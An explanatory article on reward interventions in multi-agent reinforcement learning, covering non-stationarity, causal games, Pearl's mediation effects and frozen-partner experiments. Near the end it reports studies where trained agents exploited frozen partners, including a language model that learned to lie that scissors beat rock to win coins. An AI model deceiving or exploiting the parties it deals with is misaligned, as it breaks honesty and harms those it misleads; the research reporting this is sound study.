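# Changing one agent's reward while its partners are also learning: what frozen, co-retrained and fixed-population tests show

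## What changes when one agent's reward is changed and the others keep learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a reward, which is a number that rates the result. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several programs at once in a shared environment, and researchers have applied it to areas such as traffic lights, financial trading, vehicle fleets and strategy games. Each program is a co-learner to the others, meaning a partner or opponent that is still learning.

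Agents that learn together sometimes settle into behaviour that nobody planned. A designer who dislikes the behaviour or wants to know its cause may change one agent's reward and train again. The result is hard to interpret because the other agents also learn from the changed agent's new behaviour.

### Agents, policies and Markov games

An agent is the program that observes and acts. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, separate the policy from the learning algorithm, the process that updates it. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state to an end state or a step limit. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. The goal of training is a policy with a high expected return.

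The designer writes the reward function, which is the agent's specification, and the agent learns its behaviour. An emergent strategy is a learned pattern of behaviour that no designer specified directly.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two agents in Gathering, a game played on a small grid where apples grow. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple, and a new apple appears in the same place after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Neither agent earns any reward for a hit, but removing the rival leaves more apples for the shooter. After 40 million training steps, the agents fired often in versions of the game where apples were scarce or where a removed agent stayed out for a long time. They fired less where apples were plentiful or removals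 were short.

The usual mathematical description of such a setting is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, credit to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953 and Michael Littman's of 1994. For two agents it has these parts:

- a set of states $s$, each describing the whole situation at one moment;
- a set of actions for each agent, from which agent 1 picks $a_1$ and agent 2 picks $a_2$ at the same time (the pair is the joint action);
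- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$, the probability that state $s'$ comes next;
- a reward function for each agent, $r_1(s, a_1, a_2)$ and $r_2(s, a_1, a_2)$.

If the agents follow policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ from a starting state $s_0$, agent $i$'s expected return is

$$V_i^{(\pi_1,\pi_2)}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r_i(s_t,a_{1,t},a_{2,t})\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight (0.99 per step in Gathering, by default). Both policies appear in the superscript. An agent's return depends on what the other one does, so there is generally no single best policy for it to find, only a best response: a policy that earns the most it can get against given policies of the others.

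A reward intervention, in these terms, replaces $r_1$ with some new function and leaves $r_2$, $T$ and everything else alone.

### The same change with and without co-learners

With only one agent, the Markov game reduces to a Markov decision process, which has one transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ and one reward function $r(s, a)$. The standard theory assumes that both stay constant over time. If a designer changes $r$ and trains again, the agent will probably visit different states, but $T$ stays the same. Apart from chance, any difference in the learned behaviour therefore comes from the new reward.

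Causal tests on single agents rely on that steadiness. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) tested two agents that both reliably found a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A had trained only in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, indicated the pill's location, while agent B had trained on every combination of floor and location. With the usual pairing of floor and pill, each agent went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The researchers then moved the pill independently of the floor. When they put it on the left, B still went left with probability 0.996, but A's probability fell to 0.536, close to chance, because A had learned to follow the floor.

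The researchers rearranged the maze but left the trained agents unchanged, which is a lighter intervention than rewriting a reward function. The inference has the same form, though. They changed one thing, kept the rest fixed, and attributed the difference to that change, which works because nothing else in the maze learns.

Among co-learners, leaving the rest alone does not keep it the same. Take agent 2's side of a two-agent game, and let $\pi_1^{k}$ be agent 1's policy after $k$ training updates. What agent 2's actions lead to, and what they earn, are averages over whatever agent 1 currently tends to do:

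$$T_2^{k}(s'\mid s,a_2)=\sum_{a_1}\pi_1^{k}(a_1\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2),\qquad r_2^{k}(s,a_2)=\sum_{a_1}\pi_1^{k}(a_1\mid s)\,r_2(s,a_1,a_2).$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the transition half of this for any number of agents. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) also average over the rewards in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a change in one agent's policy changes another agent's effective reward. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If agent 1 always plays rock, agent 2's effective reward for paper is 1, and paper is its best response. If agent 1 then drifts to playing rock half the time and scissors half the time, paper is worth 0 on average, scissors −½ and rock ½. Agent 2's best response has changed from paper to rock, although the rules of the game are the same.

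Transition probabilities change in the same way in Gathering. Suppose agent 2 has taken one hit and is standing in agent 1's line of fire. If it stays put, the chance that it drops out on the next step is the chance that agent 1 fires. That might be 5% early in training and 50% later on, which would make the same action in the same spot ten times as dangerous for agent 2.

The formula does not contain $r_1$. Changing agent 1's reward leaves $T$ and $r_2$ unchanged and affects agent 2 only through what agent 1 learns to do. But when agent 1's policy changes, both of agent 2's effective functions change with it. This gives agent 2 a new training distribution, meaning the situations and consequences it meets while learning. Agent 2's policy enters agent 1's effective functions in the same way, so when agent 2 adapts, agent 1's learning problem changes too.

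### Non-stationarity

Researchers call this drift non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. The results of an agent's actions change during training because other agents are changing their policies. A single-agent environment can drift too, as Maisonhaute and colleagues point out, but there the environment itself changes. With several agents learning, the results of every agent's actions can change even when the environment stays the same.

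The simplest approach is independent learning, which ignores the problem. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used independent agents as the benchmark for agents that shared sensations, episodes or learned policies. Sharing policies or episodes sped up learning but required communication. The Gathering agents also learned independently. Each stored its recent experience, 100,000 transitions by default, and replaced old entries with new ones, so it was always learning from a fairly recent version of its rival. Leibo and colleagues assumed that one agent's learning affects the other's only by slowly changing this stored experience. They did not consider the loss of stationarity a defect, because real social situations are also non-stationary and their aim was to describe what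 emerges.

In 2017, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sorted the ways of coping with other agents' learning into five kinds, in order of sophistication. An algorithm can ignore the change, forget old data and track the new, prepare for a particular class of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, or reason about an opponent that is also reasoning about it. They also observed, importantly for experiments, that if the other agents are not learning, the environment is Markov again and single-agent methods suffice.

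Two years later, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) surveyed methods developed for neural-network agents in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They describe how agents can fall into an endless cycle of adapting to one another. One popular remedy is a centralised critic, which estimates how good an agent's actions are and, during training only, has access to what all the other agents observe and do, so a change in a partner's behaviour no longer looks like an unexplained change in the world.

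These remedies are meant to help agents learn well while their partners are changing, not to show whose reward produced a strategy. A centralised critic makes agent 2's estimates more stable, but agent 1's policy still changes, and agent 2's best response changes with it. A smooth training run is therefore not evidence that the partners' adaptation had little effect on the outcome.

It is also a mistake to treat the partners' drift as noise when attributing effects to the reward change. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, explains that the drift comes from the other agents' learning, which has a structure of its own. Noise would tend to cancel over enough repetitions of the experiment, but a partner's systematic response to the changed agent will not, because it can appear in the same direction every time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions treating the drift as noise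 as a practical option for a learning agent, and this may be good enough when the goal is only to get an agent to learn something useful.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change because other agents have updated their policies, even if its own policy and the environment stay the same. So if agent 2's return falls after agent 1's reward is changed, that alone does not show that agent 2 is behaving differently.

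The partners' response can also be drastic. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies coordination games, where agents do well by settling on matching choices. It finds that each learning step by one agent shifts the distribution of its partner's actions. Under standard learning methods, cooperation collapses irreversibly once the noise in the partner's behaviour passes a critical threshold. The analysis covers only one family of games, but in such games a small change to one agent's reward could plausibly end cooperation across the whole group.

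The problem can continue after training ends. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss it as a form of distributional shift, in which machine-learning systems tend to do badly in conditions unlike those they trained in. They say that other agents' actions and adaptations are a key source of such shifts, and that single-agent approaches often ignore them or, at best, model them as something external. They worry most about settings where the agents' interests partly conflict. Their example is a negotiating agent that trained against counterparts with too narrow a range of tactics and is badly overconfident when it enters a high-stakes negotiation. By the same reasoning, a strategy that a designer has removed among one set of partners might come back among another.

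### A strategy that goes away

Suppose two agents in Gathering have learned to fire at each other constantly. The designer suspects agent 1's reward, so she adds a small penalty for every shot agent 1 fires and retrains both agents from scratch. Now neither fires much. What has she learned about the cause of the shooting?

Several explanations fit this result. The penalty may have made firing a worse choice for agent 1 whatever agent 2 did. Or it may have been too small for that and only made agent 1 fire slightly less often early in training. Agent 2, attacked less, would then have learned to spend its time on apples and rarely fire back, which would in turn have changed what agent 1 learned. In that case, the reduced firing is due as much to agent 2's adjustment as to the penalty. Or the penalty may have had no effect, and the second run was peaceful by chance, as some runs with the original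 reward would also have been.

Repeating the training many times with and without the penalty would help rule out luck and could establish that groups trained with the penalty tend not to end up shooting. That is enough if the researcher only wants the shooting to stop. It would not show whether agent 1's old reward was enough to produce the shooting or whether a partner also had to be learning at the same time, which matters once agent 1 has to play with a different partner. The published Gathering experiments don't answer this either, because Leibo and colleagues varied how fast apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out, which changes the game for both agents at once.

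The agents' learning algorithms face a smaller version of the same problem. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that share one reward for collecting resources. Agent A sees a resource and walks away from it just as agent B picks up another. The shared reward is positive, so A's algorithm may reinforce walking away, because it cannot separate A's contribution from B's using the reward alone. A designer who only compares results from before and after the reward change cannot separate the agents' contributions either, but unlike agent A, she can choose which agents learn and whom they learn with.

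Three experimental designs treat the partners differently. In the frozen-partner design, the experimenter retrains only the agent whose reward she changed, while its partners keep the policies they learned in a baseline run, where every agent had its original reward. In the co-retrained design, she changes the one reward and trains all the agents again from the start. In the fixed-population design, she chooses a single set of partner policies without regard to the reward change, then trains or tests the agent among them with both the old reward and the new one.

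## By what path does one agent's reward alter another agent's behaviour?

In each round of an invented game about a shared fishery, agent 2 either overharvests or restrains itself, and agent 1, which cannot see that choice, decides whether to issue a fine. If agent 2 overharvests, it gets 3 when agent 1 does not fine and −2 when agent 1 does. If it restrains itself, it gets 2 either way. Agent 1 gets −1 for any fine and 0 otherwise. Because fining always lowers its reward, agent 1 learns never to fine, so agent 2 learns to overharvest every time.

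Now a designer changes agent 1's reward for fining an overharvester from −1 to +1. Agent 1 still gets −1 for fining a restrained agent. Agent 2 will end up behaving differently even though none of its own rewards have changed.

### The change, update by update

Let $x$ be the probability that agent 1 fines and $y$ the probability that agent 2 overharvests. The expected rewards per round are

$$V_1^{\text{old}}=-x,\qquad V_1^{\text{new}}=x(2y-1),\qquad V_2=2+y(1-5x).$$

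A very simple learner nudges its own probability in whichever direction raises its own expected reward, given what the other agent is doing at the moment. If both agents do this simultaneously with step size $\alpha$, and stay between 0 and 1, then

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial x},\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+\alpha\,(1-5x_k).$$

The slope $\partial V_1/\partial x$ is −1 under the old reward and $2y_k-1$ under the new one. Agent 1's reward appears only in agent 1's update. With both probabilities starting at 50% and $\alpha=0.1$, the first few updates go like this:

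| Updates so far | Fining, old reward | Fining, new reward | Overharvesting, old reward | Overharvesting, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 30% | 47% | 25% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 41% | 20% | 6.5% |

After the first update, agent 1's policy differs between the two runs but agent 2's does not, because agent 2 was responding to agent 1's starting policy, which was the same in both. Agent 2's policy first differs after the second update, when it responds to an agent 1 that fines 50% of the time instead of 40%. In the third update, agent 2's change affects agent 1. Under the new reward, agent 1's fining rate falls to 41%, whereas it would have fallen only to 42% if agent 2 had still been overharvesting 25% of the time. The effect is small, but from here on every update by either agent depends partly on how the other has responded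 to it.

The same order holds for large neural networks if both runs start from the same parameters and use the same random numbers, though details of the training code can change it. If the agents take turns and agent 2 updates second, agent 2 can differ between the runs in the first round. If each agent learns from stored experience, as the Gathering agents did, agent 2's response builds up slowly. If the two agents share network weights, a common way to save computation, agent 1's first update also changes agent 2, before agent 2 has experienced any change in agent 1's behaviour.

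### The same path as a graph

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops a general way to draw such dependencies. A causal game is a diagram of a game's chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows for causal influence. The diagram leaves the probabilities of the decisions for the agents to choose. A mechanised causal game adds a node for each chance event, decision and payoff, representing the rule that governs it. For a decision, the rule is the agent's policy, which the paper calls a decision rule. For a payoff, it is the set of parameters that turn events into a score, which in reinforcement learning means the reward function. Arrows between the rule nodes show which rules an agent has to take into account when it chooses its policy.

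The running example is a job market. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system is given the worker's education but not their temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one.

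If the worker and the firm each play a best response to the other, then once the worker knows the firm's hiring policy, also knowing the firm's payoffs doesn't change the worker's best policy. For example, if the firm rejects everyone without a degree, the worker's best policy is the same whether the firm does so to avoid lazy workers or for some other reason. Hammond and colleagues therefore delete the arrow from the firm's payoff parameters to the worker's policy and, for the same reason, the arrow from the worker's payoff parameters to the firm's policy.

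The fishery has the same structure. Agent 1's reward affects agent 1's policy, which affects agent 2's policy, which in turn affects agent 1's policy. Agent 1's reward does not directly affect agent 2's policy.

The last arrow, back to agent 1, creates a cycle in the graph, since each agent's best response depends on the other's. Cycles can have several solutions or none. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer a causal question with a set of values, one for each equilibrium (a combination of policies in which every agent is playing a best response). Unrolling the training run, as in the table above, removes the cycle, because each policy depends only on the policies one update earlier. But the answer then depends on the starting point and the step size, which the equilibrium analysis ignores.

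### When there is a direct path

Whether the arrow is missing depends on what agent 2 can observe. Hammond and colleagues prove that a rule matters to an agent that plays best responses if the rule can change the agent's own payoff even after accounting for what the agent sees and does, or if it can change what the agent sees. So if agent 2 observes agent 1's reward before acting, agent 1's reward function matters to agent 2 directly.

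Suppose that agents play the fishery game repeatedly and that agent 2 can see the reward agent 1 got in the previous round. Under the old reward, −1 always meant a fine and 0 meant no fine. Under the new one, a fine gives agent 1 +1 if agent 2 had overharvested. An agent 2 that had learned to hold back after seeing −1 would now misread the signal, even if agent 1 fined as often as before. Agent 2 would have to relearn what the number means, and that part of its change would not have come through agent 1's behaviour.

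If agent 2's reward is computed from agent 1's, as when both receive the team's total, changing agent 1's reward also changes agent 2's. So the change doesn't count as an intervention on one agent's reward.

### Who gets to respond

Game theorists have to specify whether agents know about a change before they choose their policies. Hammond and colleagues call a change made before the agents choose a pre-policy intervention, and the agents can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention comes after they choose, so they keep policies that may no longer suit the situation.

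The same change can help workers or halve their payoff, depending on whether the firm can respond. Suppose half the workers in the job market are hard-working. In one of the game's equilibria, everyone goes to university, the firm hires only graduates, and a worker's expected payoff is 3.5. Now suppose a lottery sends half the workers to university, regardless of temperament. If the firm knows this in advance, a degree carries no information about temperament, so the firm's best policy is to hire everybody, and the worker's expected payoff rises to 4.25. If the lottery starts after the firm has settled on hiring only graduates, the half who attend get 5 minus an average cost of 1.5 and the other half get nothing, for an average of 1.75.

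For programs that learn, "knowing about" a change means training with it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) illustrates this with a mouse that repeatedly chooses to go left or right for cheese, which is usually on the right. If someone moves the cheese for a single trial after the mouse has learned, the mouse has no chance to adapt. This corresponds to a post-policy intervention. In a pre-policy intervention, the cheese moves in every trial, so the mouse can learn from earlier trials and change its habit, and the result is measured once learning has converged.

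Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By that definition, the training process is an agent but a frozen policy generally isn't. A policy that has finished training typically doesn't use its reward function, so editing the function changes the policy's score but not its behaviour. To change the behaviour, the experimenter has to retrain the agent on the new reward, and can choose whether to retrain its partners too.

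The new reward is a pre-policy intervention for every agent in a co-retrained experiment, but in a frozen-partner experiment it is pre-policy for agent 1 and post-policy for its partners. The original framework assumed that either all the agents could respond to an intervention or none could. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) removed that restriction by having each agent respond only to the interventions visible to it. Its procedure works through the agents in order of how much they can see. It solves the game, fixes the policies of the agents who will not see the next change, applies that change and repeats the process with the remaining agents. For the fishery, this means solving the original game, fixing agent 2's policy at constant overharvesting, changing agent 1's reward and letting agent 1 choose again.

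The result may not match frozen-partner training, though, if the informed agent responds to a belief about its partner's policy, because a frozen-partner run measures the response to the actual policy. In one of the paper's examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets −5 and a lone defector gets 0. Alice alone is told that the payoff for mutual cooperation is now 0. She believes that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria and picks between them at random, while Bob always defects. Their expected total payoff falls from −4 to −4.5. If Alice were a learning program training against a frozen Bob, she would learn to defect, because he always defects and −2 is better than −5. The total would stay at −4.

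### Confounder or mediator?

The partners' adaptation is a mediator of the new reward's effect, meaning a variable that lies on the path from a treatment to an outcome. In the fishery, the designer changes the reward and agent 2 adapts as a result. Agent 2's adaptation is not a confounder, because a confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and the adaptation does not cause the reward change. Sickness, for example, confounds a comparison between patients who took a drug and patients who didn't if sicker patients are more likely both to receive the drug and to die.

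Confounders and partner adaptation need different remedies. Randomisation deals with confounders. If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, sickness no longer influences who does. But randomly choosing which training runs get the new reward does not remove partner adaptation, which will occur in every run that gets it. Randomised runs therefore measure the reward's total effect, which includes the partners' adaptation. That is a valid causal effect, but it is a mistake to read it as the direct effect, which is the effect the reward would have had on agent 1 if its partners had stayed the same.

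Partner behaviour can be a confounder if the designer reacts to it. Suppose the designer watches several runs and adds the fining bonus only in those where agent 2 has become especially greedy. Agent 2's greed then influences both whether agent 1 gets the new reward and how often agent 1 fines, so a comparison of runs with and without the bonus would mix the effect of the bonus with the effect of agent 2's greed. The designer can avoid this by deciding in advance which runs will get the bonus.

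### Three effects

Let $Y(r,p)$ be some outcome, such as the fining rate, when agent 1 learns with reward $r$ and its partners have policies $p$. Write $p_{\text{old}}$ for the policies that the partners learned in the baseline run and $p_{\text{new}}$ for those they reach when all the agents train together with agent 1's new reward. Then

$$\text{frozen-partner effect}=Y(r_{\text{new}},p_{\text{old}})-Y(r_{\text{old}},p_{\text{old}}),$$

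$$\text{adaptation effect}=Y(r_{\text{new}},p_{\text{new}})-Y(r_{\text{new}},p_{\text{old}}),$$

$$\text{total effect}=Y(r_{\text{new}},p_{\text{new}})-Y(r_{\text{old}},p_{\text{old}}).$$

The first two add up to the third, because the middle term $Y(r_{\text{new}},p_{\text{old}})$ cancels.

In the fishery, the baseline has no fines and constant overharvesting. If agent 2 is frozen at that behaviour, every fine now earns agent 1 a point, so agent 1's best response is to fine 100% of the time. If agent 2 can still learn, it will stop overharvesting, because under constant fines overharvesting earns it −2 and restraint earns it 2. Once agent 2 restrains itself, each fine loses agent 1 a point, so agent 1 does better to stop fining. Overharvesting then becomes agent 2's better choice again, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

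The only equilibrium is one where both agents randomise, and each rate must leave the other agent indifferent between its two options. Agent 2 is indifferent when $3(1-x)-2x=2$, which gives a fining rate of 20%. Agent 1 is indifferent when $y-(1-y)=0$, which gives an overharvesting rate of 50%. (Agent 1's fining rate at equilibrium thus depends on agent 2's payoffs, so a change to agent 2's reward could move it too.)

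| Outcome | Baseline | New reward, partner frozen | New reward, both adapt | Frozen-partner effect | Adaptation effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fining rate | 0% | 100% | 20% | +100 points | −80 points | +20 points |
| Overharvesting rate | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 | −50 points | −50 points |
| Agent 2's reward per round | 3 | −2 | 2 | −5 | +4 | −1 |

Against a partner that cannot adapt, the bonus takes agent 1 from never fining to always fining. When agent 2 can adapt, its response cancels most of that effect, and fining rises by only 20 points. A designer who looked only at this total could easily mistake the bonus for a weak incentive.

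A fair comparison uses behaviour, or a score that the intervention did not change, as the outcome rather than agent 1's own reward. The intervention changed how that reward is calculated, so it could rise just because the same fines now add more to it.

### Pearl's direct and indirect effects

These definitions closely follow those in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001), a theoretical paper about separating the routes by which a cause acts. In one of its examples, a drug gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or alter how well the drug works. The drug's natural direct effect is the change it produces when each patient's aspirin intake stays at what it would have been without the drug. The frozen-partner effect is this same effect with the new reward in place of the drug and the partners' policies in place of the aspirin.

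Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter sets the aspirin dose. This effect can be present even when the natural direct effect is zero. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when treated, and the drug might work for that patient only in combination with aspirin. The drug then has no natural direct effect, because without it the patient would take no aspirin, but it has a clear controlled direct effect at any aspirin dose that makes it work. Training agent 1 with partners chosen by the experimenter also measures a controlled effect, so the result depends on which partners are chosen. If agent 2 overharvested less than half the time, the new reward would produce no fines.

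In one of Pearl's examples, a firm that wants to know whether to conceal a decision from a competitor needs the decision's natural direct effect, which leaves out the competitor's reaction. The frozen-partner effect similarly predicts what agent 1 will do among partners that won't learn about its new behaviour. If they will learn about it, the total effect is the better guide.

The adaptation effect differs from Pearl's more familiar natural indirect effect, which keeps the treatment at its old value and changes only the mediator. In the fishery, agent 1 would keep its old reward but face a partner that overharvests half the time. Agent 1 would still never fine, because it would still lose a point for each fine, so the natural indirect effect on fining is zero. Adding this to the natural direct effect of +100 gives 100, but the total effect is 20.

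Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models but not in general. The total effect does equal the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, even in nonlinear models. If the agent keeps the new reward but its adapted partner is replaced by the old one, fining rises from 20% to 100%, so the reverse indirect effect is +80 points. The direct effect is 100 points, so the total effect is 100 − 80 = 20 points. The adaptation effect is the reverse indirect effect with its sign flipped. It describes what the partner's adaptation does to an agent that already has the new reward, which can be very different from what it would do to an agent with the old one.

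### "Direct" in the theory of interference

Another branch of statistics uses the same words for something else. Experimenters usually assume that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which treatment other people receive. *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) points out that this assumption clearly fails in many settings, such as infectious disease, where a vaccination can protect people who did not receive it. Statisticians call this dependence interference, and it is built into any setup where agents learn together.

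Agents that learn together influence one another. Because of this interference, a designer can't measure the effect of a new reward by comparing treated and untreated agents in the same training run. If five of ten harvesters in a fishery receive the new reward, the other five learn among treated neighbours, so they don't show what would have happened without the intervention. Separate training runs don't influence one another, so the whole run is the natural unit to randomise and count.

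*Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* describes the direct effect as a comparison between treated and untreated people, with the share of treated people around them held constant. The indirect or spillover effect compares untreated people at two different shares. The paper warns that these typically differ from the effects with the same names in mediation analysis. In the fishery, agent 2 never receives a new reward, so under these definitions the whole +20 points in agent 1's fining rate is a direct effect, including everything due to agent 2's adaptation, and the 50-point fall in agent 2's overharvesting is spillover. Under Pearl's mediation definition, the direct effect on fining is +100 points. A claim about the "direct effect" of a reward change therefore needs to specify whether the partners' rewards or their behaviour stayed constant.

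### What the loop does to mediation analysis

Researchers generally can't recover the frozen-partner effect by training many populations with and without the new reward, logging how the partners behaved, and adjusting for that behaviour. This would be the equivalent of an ordinary mediation study, in which a researcher records the treatment, the mediator and the outcome for many subjects and estimates statistically how much of the effect passed through the mediator.

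*Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) sets out the obstacle, which it credits to a 2005 proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. Natural direct and indirect effects cannot, in most settings, be worked out from data if the treatment affects some third variable that in turn affects both the mediator and the outcome. They call this variable a recanting witness. In the fishery, agent 1's early policy is one. The new reward leaves agent 1 fining at 50% after the first update instead of 40%. That difference influences agent 2's later policy and also carries forward into agent 1's own later policy. To isolate the direct effect, agent 1's early fining rate would need to be 50% for the purposes of its own later learning and 40% for the purposes of agent 2's. In any co-trained run it has only one value. (Here the word "confounder" does apply: agent 1's early policy is a common cause of the mediator and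 the outcome, even though partner adaptation does not confound the reward change itself.)

Pearl notes that holding each patient's aspirin at its untreated level would mean testing the same patient with and without the drug, which is rarely feasible. With software agents, an experimenter can do the equivalent by saving agent 2 from the baseline run and loading it into a new run where agent 1 has the new reward. This run pairs the new reward with the baseline partner, a combination the logs can never contain.

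An experimenter could replay the whole series of policies that agent 2 had during the baseline run or load only the last one. In the fishery, both choices lead to constant fining, given enough training, because the series ends in constant overharvesting. The results could differ in games where early experience has a lasting effect on what agent 1 learns.

The run where both agents adapt raises a subtler problem, because Pearl's derivation relies on a rule that learners can break. Under this rule, called composition, forcing the mediator to take the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing. Suppose the experimenter takes agent 2 from the equilibrium under the new reward, freezes it at 50% overharvesting, and retrains agent 1 against it with that same reward. Every fining rate now earns agent 1 an average of zero, so the simple learner from the start of this section would begin at a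 fining rate of 50% and stay there. It wouldn't move to 20%, because that rate arose from agent 2's ability to overharvest less if agent 1 fined more, and a frozen copy can't respond.

So $Y(r_{\text{new}},p_{\text{new}})$ must come from the run where both agents were learning, not from retraining agent 1 against a frozen copy of its adapted partner. The adaptation effect of −80 points therefore includes the effects of both agent 2's freedom to respond and its final policy.

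Even that run may not give a single number, because the simple learners in the fishery never settle at the equilibrium. When agent 1 fines more than 20% of the time, agent 2 overharvests less. Once overharvesting falls below 50%, agent 1 fines less, and once fining falls below 20%, agent 2 overharvests more, and the cycle repeats. If both rates start at 50% and the learning steps are very small, the agents end up in a closed loop in which fining swings between 0% and 40% and overharvesting between about 18% and 82%. Larger steps make the swings wider. An experimenter who stopped training at an arbitrary moment could report a total effect on fining anywhere from 0 to +40 points. Averaged over a full small-step loop, fining is 20% and overharvesting is 50%, the same as at equilibrium, so in this game a long average recovers the total effect of +20 points on fining.

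## What does retraining one agent against frozen partners show?

An experimenter can measure the frozen-partner effect in five steps.

1. Complete a baseline run, continuing until the agents' behaviour settles.
2. Save the partners' policies and switch off their learning, so that their parameters never change again.
3. Put a new, untrained agent 1 among these partners and train it on the changed reward.
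4. Put another untrained agent 1 among the same partners and train it on the original reward, with the same algorithm and the same amount of training. This is the control copy.
5. Compare how the two copies behave, and repeat everything from several baseline runs.

A frozen partner still reacts to agent 1. Freezing fixes its policy, but the actions that policy chooses depend on the situation. For example, a pricing program that learned to answer a low price with a low price will keep doing so, but it can't learn a different response.

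Freezing also turns agent 1's task back into a single-agent problem. Agent 1's effective transition function and reward, averaged over the partner's actions as before, no longer change while it trains. With $\bar T_1$ and $\bar r_1$ for these fixed functions, the best policy satisfies, for every state and action,

$$Q^*(s,a_1)=\bar r_1(s,a_1)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar T_1(s'\mid s,a_1)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

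$Q^*(s,a_1)$ is the return from taking action $a_1$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. If the partner remembers earlier events, its memory must be included in the state. A computer can solve these equations exactly for a small game and find agent 1's best response without training. In a large game, the experimenter has to train an agent, which may not get close to the best response.

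### Why there has to be a control copy

Step 4 is needed even though the baseline run already contains an agent 1 with the original reward and the same partners. That agent learned alongside its partners, starting when they were as unskilled as it was, while an untrained copy faces trained partners from its first step. If they are strong opponents, the copy may lose every game and get no information about which of its actions were better than others. If their policies have a weakness, it has all of its training to find it, whereas the original agent's partners kept changing as it learned.

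Comparing the new-reward copy with the original agent therefore mixes two differences:

$$Y_{\text{new}}-Y_{\text{original}}=(Y_{\text{new}}-Y_{\text{control}})+(Y_{\text{control}}-Y_{\text{original}}).$$

The first bracket is the frozen-partner effect. The second is the effect of training agent 1 from scratch with partners that have already finished training, which is independent of the reward change. This second effect is zero in the fining game, where a new agent 1 with the old reward still learns never to fine, but it can be large elsewhere.

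In an early example, *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) took simulated humanoid robots that had learned two-player contests by playing each other, froze one player and trained a new opponent against it. They rewarded the new opponent for winning, which was also the goal of the opponent it replaced. In a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, the new blocker learned to collapse on the ground, and the runner often fell over as well. Blockers that had trained alongside learning runners did not do this. A designer who had also changed the blocker's reward, and who had no control copy, might well have blamed the new reward for the collapsing.

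Language models are similarly sensitive to the partner. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other player values each at 1. They exchange one message each and then propose how many coins to take. If they ask for too many, the game shares the coins in proportion to their requests. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take them all.

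Copies of a model trained against each other with ordinary reinforcement learning became greedy. They reported their hands honestly, then both asked for all the coins. Piche and colleagues then trained the same kind of model, still rewarded only for its own payoff, against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI. Across three runs, the learner came to exploit the frozen model, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. The frozen model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. In eight further runs, the learner trained against frozen models that had learned to cooperate but retaliate against greed, and it became cooperative.

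So learners with one kind of reward were honestly greedy, lied or cooperated, depending on the partner. The frozen opponents were not the learner's own former partners, so these runs don't isolate the effect of restarting. They do show how much of a new strategy can come from the partners a fresh learner meets.

### What the comparison can establish

If the two copies' behavior differs more than that of copies with identical rewards, the reward change caused the difference. The partners were frozen, so their adaptation can't have contributed.

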